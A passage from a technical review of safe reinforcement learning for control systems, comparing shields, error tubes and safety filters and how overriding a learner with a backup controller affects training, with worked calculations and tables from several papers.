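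Other methods assume the worst model error separately at each step. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues argue in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) that this can be far too cautious, because the real function does not change from step to step. They also say moment matching makes safety difficult to ensure. Their method draws complete functions from the Gaussian process, simulates each over the whole horizon, and adds a margin around the resulting paths. If it draws enough functions, at least one is close to the true dynamics with a chosen probability, and that probability applies to the entire trajectory.

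The number of functions they need for a confidence of 1 − δ is

log(δ/2) / log(1 − e^−(C+φ)),

where C increases with the possible distance between the truth and the current estimate, and φ increases with the accuracy required. For 95 per cent confidence, C + φ = 5 requires about 550 functions and C + φ = 10 about 81,000. The designers must also know a bound on how irregular the true function can be.

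The calibration theory that Goodall cites requires a similar bound to calculate how many standard deviations the band must cover. The shield instead takes this number from the normal distribution, so the theory does not show that the shield's bands are wide enough.

The assumption of Gaussian distributions is easier to test, and Goodall tested it with 5,000 simulated points at each predicted step. Most of the published results for the pole passed, but on the simplest obstacle task, every prediction from step 12 to step 20 failed. The measured skew was small. Even a pass would be weak evidence about failures with a probability of 0.0001, because 5,000 points include an average of only 0.5 from that part of the distribution. In separate simulations, *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Sub-Gaussian Noise* (2025) compared predicted bounds with 100,000 trajectories and found that Gaussian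 bounds often missed their stated confidence when the noise was not Gaussian.

The invariant set needs checking too. In Goodall's road task, a vehicle must keep its speed v within ±0.01. With the published constants,

v(t+1) = v(t) + 0.001u(t) + w(t),

the backup is u = −14.04v, and w can be as large as 0.001. At the speed limit, the backup slows the vehicle by only 0.00014 in one step, so the disturbance can push the speed to nearly 0.011. Full braking, u = −2, would remove 0.002 and hold the limit. A safe command therefore exists, but this backup does not give it. Either one of the published constants is wrong or the task does not satisfy the theorem's assumption.

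### Ten simulated tasks

Goodall tested the shield on ten simulated tasks, which involved balancing a pole, driving a car out of a valley, avoiding obstacles, keeping to a speed limit and controlling a one-legged robot. Goodall compared it with four other methods. Bastani's shielding and a later dynamic version of it were both given exact equations of motion. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian limit the expected cost and use no backup.

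The table gives the average return on five of the tasks at the end of training. All three shields were safe in every evaluation, and the percentages in brackets show how often the other two methods were safe.

| Task | Goodall's shield | Bastani's shield | Dynamic shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole with a target speed | 30.7 | 43.2 | 65.1 | 152 (98%) | 171 (81%) |
| Car in a valley | 91.3 | 85.1 | 81.2 | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88%) |
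| Second obstacle task | 22.9 | −1.8 | 20.2 | 15.3 (94%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| Road | 23.0 | 22.7 | 22.8 | 22.9 (97%) | 22.9 (0%) |
| One-legged robot | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 (98%) | 624 (0%) |

Goodall reports the best return among the fully safe methods on seven of the ten tasks, including two ties. This is a good result given that the other two shields had exact models and ran without disturbances or sensor noise. But some of the differences are too small to trust. Each average comes from five runs, and on the second obstacle task the standard errors were 5.8 for Goodall's shield and 13.9 for the dynamic one.

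Safety reduced reward most on the pole task with a target speed, where CPO earned about five times as much as Goodall's shield. CPO was safe 98 per cent of the time, which equals the minimum the shield guarantees for that task, but CPO had no such guarantee.

These figures describe the end of training. Violations occurred early on, before the Gaussian processes were well calibrated. The published algorithm starts with a store of random experience, which on a real machine could mean sending random commands before the filter works. Engineers could instead collect the first data under the backup controller inside the invariant set, where safety does not depend on the learned model. The bands outside that set would be wide at first, and the shield could restrict the learner less as they narrowed.

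The invariant set for the one-legged robot, which has 11 state variables and three motors, was so small that the backup acted at every step, even with a recovery horizon of 100 steps. The return of 1,000 is one point for each step the robot stayed upright, so the learner contributed nothing. Goodall concludes that the shield's performance depends heavily on the quality of the backup and the size of the invariant set.

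Goodall enlarged the robot's set step by step and ran 256 simulations at each size, but this did not prove the set invariant. Even 256 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.2 per cent, more than a hundred times the tolerance of a single test.

### Seconds for each decision

The formulas were much faster than sampling. Goodall measured the time to choose one action for the pole-balancing task, using a model with 1,000 data points.

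| Recovery horizon | Formulas | 5,000 sampled paths |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.75 s | 6.9 s |
| 20 steps | 1.65 s | 35.6 s |
| 100 steps | 6.50 s | 115.8 s |

Sampling would take about 46,000 paths per decision to support a tolerance of 0.0001 with 99 per cent confidence. The formulas take the same time for any tolerance because they assume the shape of the tail, whereas sampling would have to measure it.

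Evaluating the formulas still takes too long to control a real pole of this size. With no force on the cart, the pole's lean doubles about every 0.2 seconds, so the pole would fall over before a 20-step test finished. The simulator can pause during the test, but on hardware engineers would need a faster implementation, a smaller model or a machine that moves more slowly.

### An error tube around the backup

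Engineers can avoid probabilities if they can put firm bounds on what they do not know. *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) assumes that the form of the equations is known and only some constants, such as a drone's drag coefficient, are not. It also assumes that each constant lies within a known range, the disturbance has a known maximum, and the sensors measure the full state exactly.

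The planner first computes a backup trajectory to the goal and surrounds it with a tube. A feedback controller keeps the drone inside the tube for all allowed values of the constants and all allowed disturbances. If the whole tube lies within the limits, so does the drone. This backup completes the mission cautiously, whereas Goodall's returns to a rest point.

The planner also looks for detours that would reveal more about the constants. For example, suppose drag slows the drone by C times the square of its speed, and the disturbance can change its acceleration by up to 0.1 m/s². One measurement at 1 m/s narrows C to a range of width 0.2, and one at 2 m/s narrows it to 0.05. Flying faster is more informative but may bring the drone closer to an obstacle.

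Each detour must rejoin the backup trajectory. The planner builds a tube around each detour and rejects the detour if the tube crosses a limit or the mission would exceed its cost budget. Among the remaining detours, it chooses the one with the largest predicted reduction in uncertainty, giving less weight to longer ones. If none remains, the drone follows the backup trajectory.

Naveed and colleagues prove that if the bounds hold and the drone tracks each approved tube, it stays safe and within its budget for the whole mission. The guarantee has no per-step failure probability that could accumulate, but it no longer holds if a gust exceeds the assumed maximum or the drag does not have the assumed form.

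The 2025 proof also has a gap at the point where a detour rejoins the backup. The proof requires the two planned paths to meet, but the drone may be anywhere in the tube around its path. If the detour's tube extends 0.5 metres to each side and the backup's only 0.3, a drone 0.4 metres off course reaches the meeting point outside the backup's tube. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap by requiring the detour's tube to end inside the backup's.

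In the first 2025 simulation, a six-second detour helped reduce uncertainty about drag by 88 per cent, and the mission cost was 17.5 per cent lower than for a cautious flight without learning. In the second, a narrow corridor ruled out many detours. Uncertainty about two drag coefficients fell by 34 and 89 per cent, and the mission cost fell by 18.7 per cent.

The later paper shows how much of such savings comes from deliberate exploration. It adds a drone that learns only from the data it collects on its normal route. The table gives mission costs as a percentage of the cost without learning.

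| Scenario | Learning on the normal route | Learning with detours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.9 | 64.1 |
| 2 | 78.2 | 77.7 |
| 3 | 78.2 | 77.2 |

Most of the saving came from updating the model. Deliberate detours made a clear difference only in the first scenario.

Computing a tube takes between 100 milliseconds and one second, and planning a detour takes up to a few hundred milliseconds more. This is also slow, but the planner does not have to finish before every command, because the feedback controller keeps the drone inside the approved tube in the meantime.

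A 2026 version for racing cars uses sampling instead of tubes because its backup is not safe by construction. Each approved plan may fail with a small probability, so the risk again accumulates over a long race unless the designers lower the failure probability they allow for each plan.

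## What being overridden does to the learner

Switching to a backup could make the result suboptimal, as Bandyopadhyay and Bhasin claim, for three reasons. The machine executes a command that the policy did not choose, so the training data may attribute the outcome to the wrong command. The machine also stays out of states from which the backup could not recover, so the learner cannot find out what reward those states would give. And the policy may never learn to avoid danger, because the backup always does so.

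### What to record after an override

A learner stores each step as a record of the state, the command, the reward and the next state. After an override, engineers can store the command the policy proposed or the one the machine executed. They can also store the proposed command and subtract a penalty from its reward. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a further option, storing both the penalised proposal and the executed command.

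Suppose a cart close to its limit can accelerate or brake. Braking earns a reward of 1. If the policy proposes accelerating, the backup brakes instead, which also earns 1. The learner estimates the value of each command from the rewards recorded for it and proposes the command with the higher estimate.

| What the engineers record | Estimate for accelerating | Estimate for braking | What the policy proposes |
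|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed command | 1 | 1 | either |
| Executed command, estimates start at 0 | 0 | 1 | braking |
| Executed command, estimates start at 2 | 2 | 1 | accelerating |
| Proposed command, penalty of 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | braking |

With the backup on, all four learners earn the same reward before the penalty because the cart always brakes. If the engineers remove the backup, the learner in the first row may accelerate past the limit, and the one in the third row certainly will. That learner's estimate for accelerating could have started at 2 because accelerating earns a high reward elsewhere on the track, and no record ever corrects it.

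Commands that vary continuously cause a related problem, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls action aliasing. A filter that replaces each unsafe command with the nearest safe one maps many proposals to the same command. For example, if the filter caps the cart's acceleration at 0.25 m/s², proposals of 0.3 and 0.5 produce the same motion and reward, so the learner gets no signal that 0.3 was closer to being safe. A penalty that grows with the size of the correction would provide that signal.

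### Learning to rely on the backup

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 policies to measure these effects. The three tasks were keeping a pendulum within 1 radian of upright, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions, and docking one in three. The spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from its target and must come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 m/s. The backup enforces a speed limit that is about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres and falls as the spacecraft approaches.

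For docking, Hamilton and colleagues tried four kinds of backup system. The monitor either simulated the backup's path or checked a formula for the safe set, and the system either switched to the backup or made the smallest safe change to the command. They trained policies with two algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). SAC can learn from data collected by any controller, while PPO assumes the data come from the current policy. They used ten random seeds for each combination and tested every final policy 100 times, with the backup on and with it off.

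The table gives their results for two-dimensional docking with PPO and a switching backup. Violation counts are averages per run with the backup off.

| Training | Path monitor: docked, on / off | Path monitor: violations | Formula monitor: docked, on / off | Formula monitor: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backup, no penalty | 73% / 27% | 144 | 60% / 47% | 132 |
| No backup, penalty for violations | 91% / 93% | 1.0 | 67% / 68% | 1.1 |
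| Backup, no penalty | 92% / 34% | 148 | 85% / 83% | 155 |
| Backup, penalty | 73% / 46% | 148 | 88% / 89% | 1.2 |
| Backup, executed command recorded | 2% / 0% | 90 | 0% / 0% | 18 |

The policy trained with the path monitor and no penalty is the clearest case of reliance on the backup. It docked in 92 per cent of runs with the backup and 34 per cent without it. When available, the backup controlled 137 of the 483 steps in an average run. Reliance does not always show in the docking rate. The policy trained with the formula monitor and no penalty docked almost as often without the backup as with it, but without it the policy broke the speed limit on about 155 of 230 steps.

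The penalty removed this reliance under the formula monitor but not under the path monitor. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that a switching backup with a formula for the safe set is best for training, but the difference may instead come from their reward settings. Each override reduced the learner's reward by 0.001, while each step over the speed limit reduced it by at least 0.1. Policies trained with the formula monitor and no penalty scored −22.5 in tests even with the backup on, so the spacecraft must still have exceeded the limit during many overrides. In penalised training, the learner would then have incurred the larger penalty. With the path monitor, the corresponding score was +2.0, so the learner probably incurred only the smaller one. A hundred overrides would have reduced its reward by 0.1, compared with a reward of 1 for docking. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the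 penalty's size to future work.

Smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. The policies in the first two rows trained without a backup, so the choice of monitor should not affect their results when the backup is off. Yet the docking rate in the second row is 93 per cent in one set of runs and 68 per cent in the other. The fall from 92 to 34 per cent is larger than this 25-point gap, but the difference between 68 and 89 per cent is not.

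Recording the executed command failed badly with PPO, probably because PPO's update treats the recorded command as the policy's own choice. On the pendulum, policies trained this way stayed within the limit for only 65 of 200 steps once the backup was off. With SAC, recording the executed command worked as well on the pendulum as any other kind of record. SAC rarely docked under any arrangement, and its reward settings had been chosen for PPO, so the docking results are weak evidence about which algorithm works better with a backup.

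Hamilton and colleagues found that the most consistent method overall was to train without a backup and penalise violations. When training has to be safe, they recommend a backup with a penalty.

### A policy that can run without the backup

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, designed a penalty specifically so that engineers can remove the backup after training. Their algorithm, SAILR, estimates the risk Q(s, a) that the machine will become unsafe if it takes action a in state s and follows the backup from then on. It overrides the policy when

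Q(s, a) − Q(s, backup's action) > η,

where η is a small threshold. Comparing the two risks means that the backup acts only where it would improve safety. In a state where the backup is as dangerous as the policy, the policy keeps control.

After an override, the backup brings the real machine to safety. The learner's record ends at the override with a reward of −1, so the learner never receives rewards from the backup's actions. Any standard learning algorithm can use these records.

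The penalty reliably keeps the learner from triggering the backup only if every state has at least one action that the monitor won't override. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 per step for ten steps and ends in a state where the monitor overrides every command, while a safe route earns 5 in total. After a penalty of 1, the shortcut is still worth 9, so the learner takes it. SAILR's rule prevents this because the least risky action in a state always passes the monitor's test. Wagener and colleagues prove that the best policy under their penalty then never triggers the backup.

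A policy from real training is only close to the best. If it is within ε of the best return under the penalty, two bounds apply when it runs without the backup:

loss of return ≤ 2P/(1 − γ) + ε

probability of becoming unsafe ≤ Q₀ + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε.

P is the probability that the policy used for comparison would trigger an override, γ is the discount factor, which gives later steps less weight, and Q₀ is the estimated risk of following the backup from the start. The term σ allows for errors in Q. (The probabilities are also discounted averages over runs of different lengths.)

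With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100. If the best safe policy would have a 1 per cent probability of triggering an override, the first bound allows a loss of 2 plus ε. At 50 per cent it allows a loss of 100, so it guarantees nothing. The bound allows for this loss because there are states that the learner cannot explore.

The second bound is hard to use because ε is measured in units of return. A policy that falls 1 point out of 100 short of the best has ε = 1, so the bound on the probability of failure exceeds 1. A larger penalty helps because the paper's general result divides ε by the size of the penalty. A penalty of 100 reduces that term to 0.01, but it also raises the factor that multiplies P from 101 to 200, and the learner still has to get within 1 point of the best return under the harsher penalty.

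Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on a point robot that earns reward for circling quickly inside a restricted area, and on a simulated two-legged runner that must keep one of its links within a height range. SAILR violated the limits far less often during training than CPO and two other methods that constrain expected cost. On the runner, its final return was similar to CPO's.

One variant for the runner replaced the risk estimate with a simple rule based on the predicted height after one step. It had no violations in training, but the final policy was consistently unsafe without the backup. Wagener and colleagues think the rule sometimes left the learner with no permitted action. The variants that planned several steps ahead produced policies that were safe without the backup. Training without violations therefore does not show that the policy has learned to be safe.

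### Newer results on removing the filter

Newer work supports using a penalty if engineers intend to remove the filter. *CBF-RL* (2025) compares policies trained with a barrier filter, with a safety term in the reward, with both, and with neither. The policy trained with both reached its goal even without the filter, but the one trained with the filter alone performed well only when the filter was active.

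In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the policy chooses each command and how long to hold it, and longer intervals reduce communication. Disabling both the backup and its penalty shortened the average interval from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum and from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds on a cart balancing a pole. This suggests a backup can improve what a policy learns, although the test does not separate the backup's effect from the penalty's.

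*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports that a safety filter made training converge faster for a drifting vehicle, and that the filter's corrections became less frequent as the policy improved. This shows that the policy relied less on the filter, though one missing correction could still cause a crash.

Engineers can instead keep the filter permanently. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains and deploys robot policies with the same filter, so that each policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides. Relying on the filter then does not reduce performance as long as the filter works. The frequency of overrides still matters, because the filter could fail at each one.

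### Sampling only safe commands

Suttle, Sharma and colleagues (2024) argue in *Sampling-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* that correcting a learned policy's commands afterwards removes any guarantee that the learning algorithm converges. In their single-stage method, the policy samples only safe commands, so none need to be overridden.

Suppose a policy chooses −0.5 in 20 per cent of cases, 0 in 30 per cent and +0.5 in 50 per cent, and only +0.5 is unsafe. A filter that picks the nearest safe command would execute 0 in 80 per cent of cases. The single-stage method discards +0.5 and rescales the other probabilities, so it chooses −0.5 in 40 per cent of cases and 0 in 60 per cent. The learner uses the rescaled probabilities in its updates, so the command it records is both the one the policy chose and the one the machine executed.

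Suttle and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to a stationary point, where small changes to the policy no longer improve the expected return. The policy at that point may not be the best safe one. The designers must also know the set of safe commands in every state, and that set must never shrink to a single command.

The cart with the 10-metre limit violates this last condition at the edge of its viability kernel, where only full braking at 0.5 m/s² is safe. The designers could define the safe set as if the brakes delivered only 0.4 m/s². Any braking between 0.4 and 0.5 m/s² would then be safe at the edge of this smaller set, but a cart moving at 2 m/s would have to start braking by the 5-metre mark instead of the 6-metre mark.

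The proof also requires that the states reachable in one step fill a positive volume. Judging from the published equations, the paper's main example does not meet this condition. The simulated quadcopter moves in a plane, with four state variables and two inputs, so the states it can reach in one step form only a two-dimensional surface, which has no volume in four dimensions. This resembles the problem with the robot-arm proof. Suttle and colleagues say that their theory extends to random dynamics under standard assumptions, so a disturbance that affects every state variable might resolve the problem.

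In the simulation, the quadcopter had to fly around an obstacle to a goal. The single-stage policy learned to do this safely. A policy with a filter also stayed safe, but it failed to reach the goal when the obstacle lay directly in the way. Suttle and colleagues suggest that the filtered policy was learning the best route for a world without the obstacle while the filter kept pushing it off that route. The two policies also drew their commands from different types of probability distribution, so the test does not isolate the effect of the filter.

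### When a filter leaves the best performance unchanged

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion by treating the filter as part of the environment. Let φ(s, a) be the command that the filter sends when the policy proposes a in state s. The learner records its proposal a, together with the reward and next state that φ(s, a) produces. For the learner, this is an ordinary learning problem in which every action is safe, so an algorithm that converges on all ordinary problems of this type also converges on this one.

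A safety filter does not change the best return a safe policy can achieve, provided the filter changes only commands that would take the machine out of the maximal safe set. The best safe policy never proposes such a command, so the filter does not affect its return. No other policy can achieve more, because the filtered machine executes only safe commands. Oh and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the best return in the filtered environment is also within ε of the best safe policy's return.

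The theorem requires that:

- the filter keeps the machine in the maximal safe set and never changes a safe command;
- every training run starts in that set;
- the machine, the rewards and the filter do not change over time;
- the rewards are bounded;
- the engineers keep the same filter after training.

This answers the general form of Suttle and colleagues' objection, as long as the policy trains with the filter in place. Aliasing can still stall learning, though. If a policy proposes only commands above the filter's cap, they all earn the same reward, so training may not change the policy even if a lower command would be better. An algorithm that is guaranteed only to reach a stationary point could stop there.

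Most backup filters fail the first condition because the recoverable set is smaller than the viability kernel. For example, suppose the cart has to travel the 10 metres from rest to rest as fast as possible, and can speed up or slow down at 0.5 m/s². The best policy takes 8.9 seconds. If the filter relies on the gentle backup that brakes at 0.25 m/s², the cart must start slowing down after 3.3 metres, and the trip takes 11.0 seconds. More training cannot remove the extra two seconds. Bandyopadhyay and Bhasin's complaint is correct for this filter, but the weak backup causes the delay, not switching itself.

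Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car. In one task the car had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or a surrounding wall, and in the other it had to circle quickly inside the wall. Both filters used a learned fallback policy. One judged safety with a neural network. The other simulated the fallback's path, as Bastani's shield does, and counted coming to a stop as safe.

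The simulating filter had no violations in five training runs on each task. The neural filter had some, but fewer than CPO or an unfiltered learner. Final returns with both filters matched or exceeded those of the other methods, and the simulating filter also sped up learning on the circling task. Oh and colleagues suggest that it did so by keeping the car from wasting time on crashes. These results show that a practical filter need not reduce performance. They don't test the theorem directly, because neither filter was perfect, and it is easy to design a backup controller for a car that can stop. Goodall's shield, which had a more restrictive backup, did much worse than CPO on one of the pole tasks.

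The requirement that the filter stay fixed is also hard to meet when the filter has to learn. *FAITH* (2026) trains the backup and the filter alongside the task policy, with no safety term in the policy's reward. It holds the filter fixed during each policy update, so the environment doesn't change within an update, but the filter changes between updates. The method also keeps earlier unsafe steps in its training data because the filter has to learn from them. Training therefore requires a simulator, or another setting where the machine can fail without harm, until the filter can protect the machine.
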